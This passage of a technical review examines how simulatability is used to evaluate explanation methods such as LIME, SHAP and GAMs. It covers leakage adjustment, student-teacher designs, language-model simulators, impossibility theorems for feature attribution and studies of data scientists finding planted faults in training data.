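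The match between agents and people is compatible with SimEvals working as intended, but it would also be unsurprising if they didn't. The agent without explanations was likely to come last, because the others had everything it had and more. The only informative comparison is therefore between LIME and Anchors. Among people, the gap between them is six points, with a margin of error of almost nine on each figure, and Hase and Bansal tested each method only against the baseline. Among agents, the gap depends mostly on LIME's extra information.

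### Adjusting for leakage

One remedy is to measure leakage and correct for it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed such a correction for explanations in ordinary language, where leakage is very common because a good reason usually points to its conclusion. They estimated that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They therefore did not treat leakage as a fault in itself, and asked whether the explanation contributed anything besides the answer.

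Their simulator is T5, a pretrained language model, which they trained to predict the base model's output. During training they randomly removed either the input or the explanation, so that the same simulator could later work with only one of them. It then makes three predictions for each item *i*:

- *aᵢ* is 1 if the simulator is right when it has both the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise.
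- *bᵢ* is 1 if it is right with the input alone.
- *kᵢ* is 1 if it is right with the explanation alone, in which case the explanation counts as leaking.

The explanation's effect on one item is *aᵢ* − *bᵢ*. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) averages this effect separately over the *n*₁ leaking and the *n*₀ non-leaking items, then takes the plain average of the two results:

LAS₁ = (1/*n*₁) Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*), with the sum over items where *kᵢ* = 1

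LAS₀ = (1/*n*₀) Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*), with the sum over items where *kᵢ* = 0

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose a simulator answers 100 questions, and 80 of the explanations leak:

| | Items | Right with input only | Right with both | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 50 | 78 | +0.35 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 11 | 9 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 61 | 87 | +0.26 |

Without the adjustment, the explanations appear to raise accuracy by 26 points. LAS is ½ (0.35 − 0.10) = 0.125, or 12.5 points, which is less than half of that, because the explanations that don't give the answer away slightly lowered accuracy.

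Two of Hase and colleagues' items illustrate this. One question asks what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and the explanation is "you are likely to be exhausted". The simulator predicted the answer, exhaustion, only when given the explanation, so the effect is +1, and the item is in the leaking group. Another question asks when people buy more products. The base model chose "economic boom", but the explanation, written by a person, was "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. The simulator was right only without the explanation, so the effect is −1, and the item is in the non-leaking group. Hase and colleagues got the same result on both items when they took the simulator's place.

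The correction has limits. If 97% of 1,000 explanations leak, the other 30 items determine half of the score, and each can move it by almost two points. The leaking half still rewards an explanation that only repeats the answer, since a simulator that can get the output from the explanation alone will nearly always get it from the explanation and input together. LAS₁ is then just the share of leaking items on which the input alone was not enough. The adjustment fails for LIME's full display because the approximation's prediction reveals practically every output, leaving few or no items for LAS₀.

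### Explanations only during training

The other remedy is to hide the explanations during the test. Pruthi and colleagues call the base model the teacher and the agent the student. Both students in a comparison train on the same inputs and the teacher's outputs for them, but only one of them also gets explanations. Neither has explanations during the test. If *f_T* is the teacher and *f_S* a student, the student's simulation accuracy is the probability that they agree on a new input *x*:

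*A*(*f_S*, *f_T*) = E[ 1{ *f_S*(*x*) = *f_T*(*x*) } ]

The value of the explanations is the accuracy of the student who had them minus the accuracy of the student who didn't.

This removes a trick that LAS can only correct for. Suppose an explanation method highlights the first word of a text whenever the model's output is negative, and the second word whenever it is positive. Anyone who sees the highlight during the test can learn the code and score 100%. A student who only saw such highlights during training has gained nothing, because the code just repeats outputs it already had. (One loophole is left. An explanation that listed all the teacher's internal weights would let the student copy the teacher. Pruthi and colleagues close it by allowing only formats that people can understand, such as highlighted words, and by using students with a different architecture from the teacher's.)

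A student can't ask for explanations in the test, so training has to change how it reads. Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. With attention regularisation, the student pays a penalty when its attention, the weight it gives to each word, departs from the highlighted words. With multitask learning, it has to predict the highlights as well as the output. As a check that students can benefit at all, they first used labels and highlighted passages from people who had judged film reviews:

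| Training reviews | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 75.5% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Multitask learning | 75.2% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Attention regularisation | 81.5% | 83.1% | 84.0% |

With attention regularisation, the gain falls from 6.0 points at 600 reviews to 2.9 points at 1,200. One would expect the gain to shrink in forward simulation, because the input already determines the model's output and a student with enough examples could learn to predict it without explanations.

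Pruthi and colleagues then compared seven methods for highlighting the words behind a model's prediction. Methods based on the model's attention did best, along with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. Simple gradient maps and LIME did worst. The ranking was moderately to highly consistent across different students and training methods. However, LIME did best with the students in Hase and Bansal's census task. The two evaluations used different data, base models and learners, and on film reviews LIME did not help Hase and Bansal's participants either.

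One weakness of the student-teacher design is that people may not perform as its algorithmic students do. Pruthi and colleagues also ran a study with people, and according to Chen and colleagues, its results differed significantly from the algorithmic ones. Chen and colleagues cite this difference to distinguish their own method, and add that the student-teacher design was not intended to copy the protocol of a human study. The difference isn't very surprising. Nobody can impose a penalty on a person's attention, and someone who reads film reviews already knows that "poorly acted" is a bad sign, so she learns little from seeing it highlighted. Pruthi and colleagues' students also trained on hundreds or thousands of examples, while the people in Hase and Bansal's forward test studied 16.

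The student-teacher design solves the leakage problem, but it is less like what a reader does with an explanation. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) goes further and optimises the explanations themselves so that a student model learns more from them. The resulting explanations could be very effective for teaching neural networks, but people may not find them useful.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the design with the now more common practice of giving explanations to a language model in its prompt. For explanations that use a template to turn feature attributions into sentences, the gains under the two approaches correlated weakly or negatively. They attribute this to the approaches measuring different things. Prompting tests whether an explanation helps with an immediate prediction, while the simulation design tests whether a model can learn from it.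 A method's rank under one approach is therefore poor evidence of its rank under the other.

### Language models that predict other models

A language model can take the agent's place without any training on the task. The researcher puts a few examples in the prompt, with the base model's outputs and perhaps explanations, and asks for a prediction on a new input. (The literature calls a language model in this role a simulator or predictor.)

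*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) was an early benchmark of this kind. Two small language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answered yes/no questions on twelve topics related to safety, such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and harmful requests. GPT-4 predicted the probability that the model would say yes.

Mills and colleagues designed the questions so that the predictor could not succeed through knowledge of the subject alone. If the questions were about calculus, a text that taught calculus would help GPT-4 predict the answers of a base model that usually gets calculus right, even if the text contained nothing about that model. They therefore chose questions without objective answers. Each question came from a template with five gaps, and each gap had 15 possible phrases. Some phrases appeared only in the test questions, so the predictor had to go beyond the examples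 it had seen. They also picked the templates on which a simple statistical model generalised worst.

For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions, with the base model's answers and their explanations. It never saw an explanation for the test question itself, which rules out direct leakage. One of the scores was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the base model's probability of yes is *y* and the prediction is *q*, this is

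*y* log(*y*/*q*) + (1 − *y*) log((1 − *y*)/(1 − *q*))

and lower is better. A prediction of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.8 gives about 0.09, which is a typical value for the benchmark.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation: similar questions with a different answer, the base model's own written reasons, its attention weights, and integrated gradients. Averaged over all topics, none did better than giving GPT-4 the same ten examples without explanations. On individual topics, explanations sometimes improved the predictions and sometimes worsened them. For the larger base model, the similar questions reduced the divergence on harmful requests from 0.11 to 0.08, while the written reasons raised it on hiring decisions from 0.10 to 0.13.

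A null result like this could mean that the explanations were poor or that GPT-4 could not use them. Mills and colleagues checked the second possibility by giving GPT-4 explanations known to be correct, and its predictions on new questions improved. The explanations in the main experiment were therefore at least partly responsible for the null result. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and the base models are older and smaller, so the benchmark is better evidence about how to design such a test than about how useful explanations are today.

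### Simulators that bypass the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues asked whether language models use the explanations at all. They started from ConSim, a framework for concept-based explanations that Poché and others published in 2025. Such explanations describe a prediction through ideas that the model seems to represent internally, each often shown as a list of words. For a model that guesses people's professions from short biographies, a concept that supports "dentist" might appear as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth".

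The base models were classifiers for six text datasets, which covered film reviews, news topics, emotions and professions. For the two datasets with 28 classes, Poché and colleagues used sets of three classes that the base model tended to confuse. Each simulation used 20 learning examples and 20 test texts, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions by the base model across the 40. The test texts never came with an explanation. The prompts differed in what came before them:

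- the task description and class names only
- the same, plus the 20 learning examples with the base model's predictions
- either of these, plus explanations.

The explanations were concepts from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate components), LIME attributions, or reasons written by a small language model. Each had ranked first among the methods of its type, but LIME led nine other attribution methods by only 0.001 to 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no two of the ten methods differed significantly.

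Poché and colleagues ran four simulators and compared each prompt with the matching one without explanations:

| Simulator | Concepts (three prompts) | LIME | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Better, all significant | Better, significant | No significant difference |
| Phi-4 | Better, all significant | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Better, two of three significant | No significant difference | No significant difference |
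| Llama-3.1-8B | Worse, two of three significant | Worse, significant | Worse, significant |

Except with Llama, the weakest of the four, average accuracy was between about 0.64 and 0.68 whatever the prompt contained, and concepts usually added one to three points. The gains may be small because the explanations contain little information that the simulator lacks, or because the simulator doesn't use them, since classifying the text itself is easier than predicting the base model's output. Poché and colleagues favour the second possibility, which they call the shortcut hypothesis, and offer several observations in support.

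The clearest result is from film reviews on IMDB. Because of the balancing, the base model was right about half the time. Given only the task description, every simulator agreed with the true sentiment on more than 90% of the reviews. Across all prompts, the simulators agreed with the base model on only 45–53%. They were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the base model's output, even when they were given examples of its mistakes.

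On several other datasets, simulators that had seen neither examples nor explanations still matched the base model more than 70% of the time. Always giving the true answer would match it only 50% of the time, so these simulators must have matched at least 40% of the base model's mistakes, apparently because the same texts misled both. Across all datasets, any two prompts led to the same answer for 77–90% of the texts.

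The content of the explanation also seemed to matter little. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", and treated this concept as evidence against that class. The autoencoder gave a much more sensible list about teeth, but the average score was 0.712 with both. Explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even where it disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

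None of these observations proves that simulators ignore explanations, as Poché and colleagues acknowledge. A simulator can give the same answers to two prompts because it used the explanation and the explanation confirmed what it already thought. It may also be impossible to predict a base model's mistakes on film reviews from 20 examples, with or without explanations. Hase and Bansal's participants had the same difficulty, scoring 63% on film reviews before seeing explanations, and no explanation method improved that significantly. Explanations helped more on GoEmotions, where the simulators had to distinguish classes such as anger and annoyance. This fits the idea that simulators use explanations when their own judgement is unreliable.

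### Hidden class names

ConSim guards against this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" and "Class 2". A simulator then can't answer by classifying the text on its own, and has to learn from the examples and explanations which class is which.

Poché and colleagues tested the defence with a deliberately worthless explanation that names the predicted class as the only concept, so the explanation for "surgeon" is "surgeon". When class names were visible, it was no better than no explanation (a difference of 0.002). When they were hidden, it scored higher than every real method, including the sparse autoencoder by 0.022, and 0.138 higher than no explanation. It reveals that Class 1 means surgeon, so the simulator can again classify biographies on its own.

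Hiding the names therefore replaced one shortcut with another. Removing the class names from the explanations too would not be enough, since a list of words about teeth identifies dentists just as well. But the experiment also shows that these simulators do read the explanations. They use them to decode the labels and then rely on their own judgement, so "bypass" in the paper's title is accurate only for some conditions.

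Poché and colleagues used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning, on tasks that very likely appeared in the models' training data. A larger model might be better at imitating a classifier whose labels differ from its own. It would also be better at classifying the texts, and so might rely even less on the explanation. Their results don't show which effect would be larger.

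### Showing that a simulator used the explanation

Each of these studies guards against some ways of getting a misleading score and leaves others open.

| Control | What it can reveal | Who applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Same items, no explanation | The items are easy anyway | Hase and Bansal, Hase and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Mills and colleagues, Poché and colleagues |
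| Explanation without the input | The explanation gives away the answer | Hase and colleagues |
| No explanation of the test item | Success depended on leakage | Hase and Bansal (forward test), Pruthi and colleagues, Mills and colleagues, Poché and colleagues |
| Test items balanced between the base model's hits and mistakes | The simulator solves the task instead | Hase and Bansal, Poché and colleagues |
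| An explanation known to be good | The simulator can't use explanations | Pruthi and colleagues, Mills and colleagues |
| A worthless explanation that leaks | The ranking rewards leakage | Poché and colleagues |

Poché and colleagues recommend using more of the base model's mistakes than its correct predictions, rather than an equal number of each, because imitating the model and solving the task require different answers when the model is wrong. They also recommend using unfamiliar or difficult tasks and several simulators, with results reported for each simulator.

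A more direct test would be to give the simulator explanations of a different base model, or explanations that belong to other examples. Its accuracy should then fall. If it stays the same, the explanations' content made no difference. A fall wouldn't rule out leakage, because replacing an explanation that states the answer would also lower accuracy. This test therefore has to be combined with one in which the simulator gets no explanations of the test items.

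Newer measures do not always include these controls. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compare three kinds of highlighting: single words, pairs of words, and pairs of longer passages. The base models check whether a claim follows from a piece of evidence, or one sentence from another. To measure simulatability, one of their four measures, they train an agent with the same architecture as the base model on texts with the highlights inserted, train another on the plain texts, and report the difference in how well the two predict the base model. Each kind of explanation highlights the same number of words to make the comparison fair, and pairs of passages scored best.

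The agent in this measure also receives the highlights during the test. Sun and colleagues set leakage aside in a footnote, arguing that highlights contain no information beyond the input. The highlighted words are all in the input, but the choice of which words to highlight adds information because it depends on the base model's output. The code with the first and second word works this way. Sun and colleagues also cite Pruthi and colleagues to support replacing a person with an agent, although that design withheld explanations during the test and, according to Chen and colleagues, gave different results from people.

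The measure is still in use. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the paper as a chapter. The paper's agents could have learned from genuinely informative highlights, from a pattern that encodes the output, or from both. Training another agent on the positions of the highlights, with the words removed, would help distinguish these possibilities. If that agent predicted the base model's output well, the positions would be leaking the output.

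## Predicting the effect of changing one feature

In forward simulation, the agent predicts the base model's output, which an explanation can reveal. The next use case avoids this problem by also giving the agent the output and asking whether it would rise if one feature increased and the others stayed the same. For example, a refused applicant might wonder whether another year in his job would improve his score.

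Chen and colleagues took the question from a criticism of SHAP. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that a feature can have a positive score even though increasing it would not increase the prediction. Negative scores have the same problem. The refused applicant's SHAP scores are −35 for income, −5 for debt and −4 for years in the job, but only increasing his debt would lower the prediction. Income and years in the job have negative scores because he has less of both than the reference applicant. His LIME weights (+1, −1 and +2) have the right sign for all three features.

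This question is narrower than the one a counterfactual explanation answers. The applicant's counterfactual, an income of 50, would get him approved but leaves his years in the job unchanged, so it doesn't show their effect. A counterfactual that changes several features can even be misleading about the effect of one of them. If he took a new job with an income of 52, his years in the job would drop to zero and his score would rise from 26 to 52, but only because of the income. Chen and colleagues left out counterfactual methods for these reasons and tested LIME, SHAP and a GAM.

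### A separate model for every question

The data are synthetic, with two features. Each data point comes from a saddle-shaped function, which curves upwards along one feature and downwards along the other:

*y* = (*x*₁ − *a*)² − (*x*₂ − *b*)² + 30

The critical values *a* and *b* are random numbers between 10 and 15, and in half of the functions the two squared terms swap signs. The question is always whether *y* rises if *x*₂ increases. With the signs as written, *y* peaks at *x*₂ = *b*, so the answer is yes when *x*₂ is below *b* and no when it is above. With the signs swapped, *y* is lowest at *x*₂ = *b*, so the answers are reversed.

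If every question used the same function, the agent could memorise the answers. With a peak at 13, for example, the agent could score almost 100% without an explanation just by learning to say yes when *x*₂ is below 13. Chen and colleagues therefore created 10,000 functions, trained a separate base model on 5,000 points from each, and took one observation from each model. They also drew the features in these observations from a narrower range, 11.25 to 13.75, so that *b* lies outside it half the time. This makes the answer harder to infer from the features and the prediction alone.

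The labels come from the saddle functions, and Chen and colleagues checked by eye that the base models followed them smoothly. Except for the GAM, these models were built with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Such a model's output normally changes in small steps, so a tiny increase in a feature usually doesn't affect it. LIME can still find the direction of change because it compares copies of the data point spread over a wider area.

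### Identical observations with opposite answers

An idealised calculation shows why LIME has an advantage here. (It uses exact functions instead of trained models, and the numbers are not from the paper.) Let *a* be 12 and *b* be 13, with each feature spread evenly within 5 of its critical value. The average prediction is then 30. Because the function is a sum of one term per feature, the SHAP value of *x*₂ is its own term minus that term's average:

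−(*x*₂ − 13)² + 25/3

This is about 8.08 at both *x*₂ = 12.5 and *x*₂ = 13.5. The slope along *x*₂ is −2(*x*₂ − 13), which is +1 at the first point and −1 at the second. The last column of the table uses a second function, with *b* = 12.

| | *b* = 13, at (12.5, 12.5) | *b* = 13, at (12.5, 13.5) | *b* = 12, at (12.5, 12.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| SHAP value of *x*₁ | −8.08 | −8.08 | −8.08 |
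| SHAP value of *x*₂ | 8.08 | 8.08 | 8.08 |
| Slope along *x*₂ | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Does the prediction rise with *x*₂? | Yes | No | No |

The SHAP agent would receive identical numbers in the first and last columns, but the correct answers are opposite, so it has to get one of them wrong no matter how much it trains.

The GAM has the same problem, even though it can represent a saddle of this kind as a sum of one curve per feature. The problem arises because the agent receives only the height of each curve at the data point, which carries the same information as the SHAP value. Anyone who saw the whole curve for *x*₂ could tell how changing *x*₂ would affect the prediction.

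LIME's weight estimates the slope, so its sign gives the direction of the effect. Saddle functions also suit LIME particularly well. If the altered copies are spread symmetrically around the data point, the best straight line through a quadratic curve has the same slope as the curve at that point, no matter how widely the copies are spread.

The same reasoning limits the SHAP agent's accuracy. From exact SHAP values, the agent can at best learn whether *x*₂ has a peak or a valley and how far away it is, but not on which side. It can work out the side only if the other possible position falls outside the range from 10 to 15. This happens for a quarter of the observations, and for the rest the agent has to guess. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

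### Agents and crowdworkers

The table shows the agents' accuracy by number of training observations, and the accuracy of people given the same kinds of information in a user study by Chen and colleagues. The margins for people are 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9% | 94.5% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 56.3% | 52.5% | 57.3% | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
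| GAM | 56.0% | 53.5% | 57.3% | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| None | 52.1% | 55.6% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |

With 1,000 observations, the standard errors for SHAP and GAM are 3.1 and 1.8 points, so both results are consistent with the limit of 62.5%. These agents had probably learned nearly everything they could from the scores. The small lead over the agent without explanations is also within the margin of error.

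For the user study, Chen and colleagues recruited 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 20 to each condition. They presented the two features as the height and length of a piece of furniture, and the prediction as its price. They asked participants whether the price would go up if the piece were longer, and told them to ignore anything they knew about real furniture. Except in the baseline condition, each measurement came with its LIME, SHAP or GAM score, labelled an "importance score".

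LIME was significantly better than each of the other conditions (*p* = 0.0017 against SHAP, 0.0016 against GAM and 0.007 against no explanation), and the others did not differ significantly from one another. (Some of these *p*-values do not fit the averages, since the largest gap should have the smallest one. But a recalculation from the reported averages and spreads also gives LIME a significant lead over all three.)

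Accuracy varied widely in the LIME group, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, compared with 13 to 16 in the other groups. Chen and colleagues believe that many participants, but not all, worked out how to use the scores. If 8 of the 20 had answered every question correctly and the other 12 had guessed, the average would be 70% and the standard deviation about 27 points, close to the actual results. Most participants may therefore have scored well above or well below the actual average of 69%.

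Chen and colleagues describe the other groups as no better than random guessing. The SHAP group did somewhat worse than guessing, with an accuracy of 41% and an interval entirely below 50%. Participants may have taken a positive SHAP score to mean that the price would go up. That rule is right on half of all possible questions, so it could explain the 41% only if it happened to fail on most of the questions they saw. The low accuracy could also plausibly be due to chance, since the group without explanations fell from 58% in the practice round to 49% in the test.

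### How wording changed the strategy

Chen and colleagues ran pilot studies before settling on this design. In one, the instructions explained importance scores in more detail. A positive score meant that the measurement's value contributed to a high price, a negative score meant that it contributed to a low one, and a larger score meant a larger contribution. The scores did not show what would happen if the value changed, but many participants thought they did and answered yes whenever the length had a positive score. Several said they had followed the strategy in the instructions instead of learning from the feedback.

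For the final study, Chen and colleagues cut the definition to little more than a statement that the score represents the measurement's contribution to the price. Participants had to find their own strategy, which made the study more like the agent's training. But the rule that people took from the longer instructions is wrong only for SHAP and the GAM, and someone who followed it from the start with LIME would have scored close to 100%. In practice, a loan officer would presumably receive some guidance on what the numbers mean, and one sentence about slopes might have helped the LIME group more than 15 practice questions did.

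The mistake crowdworkers make also appears in published applied papers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists among the errors in these papers the claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score.

### A different agent

The speed at which the LIME agent learned is remarkable, since it needed only four observations to reach 93%. To test whether the ranking depended on the neural network, Chen and colleagues repeated the simulation with a LightGBM model as the agent:

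| Explanation | 4 | 16 | 64 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 48% | 48% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99% |
| SHAP | 48% | 48% | 47% | 52% | 58% |
| GAM | 48% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 57% |
| None | 48% | 48% | 48% | 53% | 52% |

With 64 or more observations, LIME is far ahead for either agent. With 4 or 16, the LightGBM agents all have the same accuracy, which suggests that each one gave the same answer to every question. This is probably because LightGBM by default requires at least 20 observations on each side of a split, so it cannot make any split with 16 or fewer.

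An agent's early results can therefore depend more on the type of agent than on the explanation. With 16 observations, about as many as the 15 practice questions people had, the LightGBM agent scores 48% with LIME and the other agent scores 94.5%, while people scored 69%. A researcher who had tried only the LightGBM agent with 16 observations would have concluded that LIME was useless for this task.

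### Why Shapley values miss the direction

Kumar and colleagues illustrate their objection with a model that has a single feature:

*f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)²

The feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average prediction is 0. Someone with *x* = 1 gets a prediction of 2, and the feature's Shapley value is 2 − 0 = 2. The prediction peaks at *x* = 1, so any change to *x* would lower it. But this person could think that a higher *x* would raise it further, because the Shapley value is positive and 1 is above average.

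Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value would not correspond to an action even if the reference were someone who got the desired outcome, which may be a better comparison than the average. Their reason is that the value is an average over several situations, and a person who changes one feature is in only one of them. If the refused applicant raised his income to the reference applicant's 60 and changed nothing else, his score would go up by 40, not by the 35 that SHAP attributes to income.

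The problem is worse when features interact. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies together independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction. For example, a model that multiplies two such features predicts 6 at both (2, 3) and (−2, −3), and each feature has a Shapley value of 3 at both points. But increasing either feature raises the prediction at the first point and lowers it at the second.

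A similar gap appears in rankings over a whole dataset. In a synthetic test with exact SHAP values, *φ-Table* (2025) found that many of the features with the largest average scores had no clear direction of effect. For example, a feature whose effect peaks in the middle of its range could matter a lot but have no overall upward or downward trend.

### The impossibility theorems

These examples could be unusual cases. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general for methods with two properties:

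- **Completeness** means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some reference data.
- **Linearity** means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the data point and that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood. Finally, it assumes that the family of possible base models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this last assumption, but linear models do not.

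Now take any rule that turns the scores into a yes or no. Let *p* be its lowest chance of being right among the models whose prediction rises, and *q* its lowest chance among those whose prediction falls. The theorem implies that

*p* + *q* ≤ 1

Tossing a coin and always answering yes both give a total of 1, so the scores are no better than guessing in this worst-case sense.

The proof relies on the scores depending on data far from *x*. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at *f*(*x*) minus the average prediction. A model that rises at *x* and another that falls there therefore have the same score if their predictions at *x* and their average predictions match, and the averages can be made to match by changing the models away from *x*. The saddles with *b* = 13 and *b* = 12 are a pair of this kind.

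A worst-case result shows only that SHAP fails for some models, whereas a SimEval measures an agent's average score over one family of models, whose regularities the agent can learn. For a linear model with independent features, Kumar and colleagues show that the Shapley value of feature *i* is *βᵢ*(*xᵢ* − E[*Xᵢ*]), where *βᵢ* is the slope and E[*Xᵢ*] is the feature's average. An agent that knew the average could recover the sign of the slope whenever the feature's value differed from that average. If Chen and colleagues had used 10,000 linear models with the same average for each feature, the SHAP agent could therefore have scored close to 100%, so its low score on saddles does not generalize to all families of models.

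Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For one simple family of curves, they prove that the sign of the score is wrong for at least a quarter of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used each feature's score to predict whether the network's average output was higher over slightly larger values of the feature than over slightly smaller ones. SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always close to random guessing. LIME and gradient-based methods did much better on some tabular datasets but not on others, and no method was much better than guessing on images. These predictions used only the size and sign of a feature's score. A SimEval agent also receives the data point, so the agent might have done better with SHAP wherever a network was nearly linear.

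Using stability as a proxy metric can penalise useful explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models, no attribution method can both vary continuously with the input and always point in a direction that helps the person. Suppose a model's score is *x*², a person needs a score of 1, and nobody can change *x* by more than 1.1. Someone at −0.5 can only succeed by going down to −1, and someone at 0.5 only by going up to 1. Everyone in between can reach at least one of the two, so a helpful attribution can never be zero there. It must therefore jump from negative to positive at some point, giving two nearly identical people opposite advice.

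### Beyond two features

The saddle experiment is a strong test of the claim that a well-regarded explanation can lack the information needed to answer a particular question. It is weaker evidence that LIME would help with this question elsewhere. Chen and colleagues used two features because participants in their pilots struggled with three or more. An agent can easily pick the relevant weight out of twenty weights, so its accuracy might stay close to 100% on data where people get little benefit from LIME.

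The saddles are also unusually simple. Unlike the lender's model, they contain no interactions, and their curves are regular enough that the size of LIME's neighbourhood doesn't matter. It does matter for *f*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x* at *x* = 0, where a line fitted to evenly spread points slopes downwards if the points extend 1 in each direction and upwards if they extend 2. The question also becomes ambiguous, because a small increase in *x* lowers the prediction while an increase of 2 raises it. Chen and colleagues recommend defining the label by averaging the predictions over a region that an expert considers meaningful. LIME would then need a neighbourhood of a similar size to be reliable.

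More realistic tests exist, but they don't isolate the explanation's effect. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts a household's weekly electricity consumption from nine features. They changed the three most influential features at once and asked two language models whether the prediction would be higher, lower or about the same. Given SHAP scores, the language models were right 53.3% of the time. Adding a written account of the scores raised this to 57.9%, which was not a significant improvement. Lukassen and colleagues compare these figures with a chance rate of 33.3%, but the correct answer was "higher" in 28 of the 60 cases, so always answering "higher" would have scored 46.7%. They also didn't test the language models without SHAP. Most of the features were consumption in earlier weeks, and a language model could guess without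 any explanation that higher past consumption leads to a higher prediction.

Even a correct answer may be of limited use to the person who asks. Chen and colleagues note that it doesn't show whether the change is feasible or how much effort it would take. It also applies only if the other features stay constant, although in real life features often change together, as when a new job raises an applicant's income and resets his years of service.

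For anyone who can run the base model, there is a simpler method than any of these explanations, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing and calculate what it costs for a harder question, whether the model reacts at all to changes within a given range. If *δ* is the width of the range, *ε* the smallest reaction that counts and *L* the steepest slope the model can have, then *n* runs at random values detect a reaction with a probability of at least

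1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. For ten features that can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 runs. Answering the applicant's question about one more year in his job takes only one extra run, but he has to persuade the lender to do it.

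## Detecting errors in training data

Anyone who can run the lender's model can change the years-in-job feature to test the effect of one more year. A fault in the training data is harder to find this way, because a model that learned from wrong records can reproduce them faithfully. Whether there is a fault is also a question about the whole model, and many explanations of single predictions may show no trace of it.

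### Eleven data scientists

The faults that Chen and colleagues simulated come from *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), a study of data scientists by Kaur, Nori and colleagues. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then planted examples of these problems in census data from 1994 and trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model with an explanation tool. Six used a GAM and five used SHAP. Both tools plotted each feature's score against its value, among other displays.

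Two of the planted problems became use cases for SimEvals:

- **Missing values.** Data scientists often fill gaps in a dataset with the average. Kaur and colleagues replaced the age of 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 with 38, the average age in the data.
- **Redundant features.** The data recorded education twice, once as a category and once as a number. A model can divide the importance of education between the two, so that each seems less important than education really is.

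A made-up example with similar proportions to the census data shows what the first fault does. Suppose that 2,500 of 10,000 people are high earners, including 80 of the 250 people aged 38 (32%). If 250 other high earners are given a false age of 38, then 330 of the 500 people listed as 38 (66%) will be high earners. A model trained on these data learns that people aged 38 are unusually likely to be high earners, so the plot for age has a spike there.

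Four of the eleven participants raised the missing values problem and three raised the redundant features. These counts are generous, because Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or desire to test further. However, they asked participants about the relationship between age and income, not whether anything was wrong with the data. One participant noticed the spike, was "not sure why" it was there, and decided that it "makes sense". Another compared averages in the dataset, found that they agreed with SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. That check could not have revealed the fault, because the averages came from the same faulty data that the model accurately reflected, and SHAP had described the model correctly.

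Chen and colleagues read the study as a sign that both tools may be useful for finding these faults, but the study could not establish that they are. It had no comparison group working without a tool, and some participants might have found the problems from the data alone. With five or six people per tool, it was too small for a meaningful comparison between GAM and SHAP. All of the participants had faulty data, so the study could not show how often they would have suspected faults in clean data.

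Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those with the GAM read the plots more accurately than those with SHAP, but few people with either tool expressed suspicion about the data or the model. Only 1.9% could accurately describe what the scores in the single-feature plots represented.

### How many data points it takes

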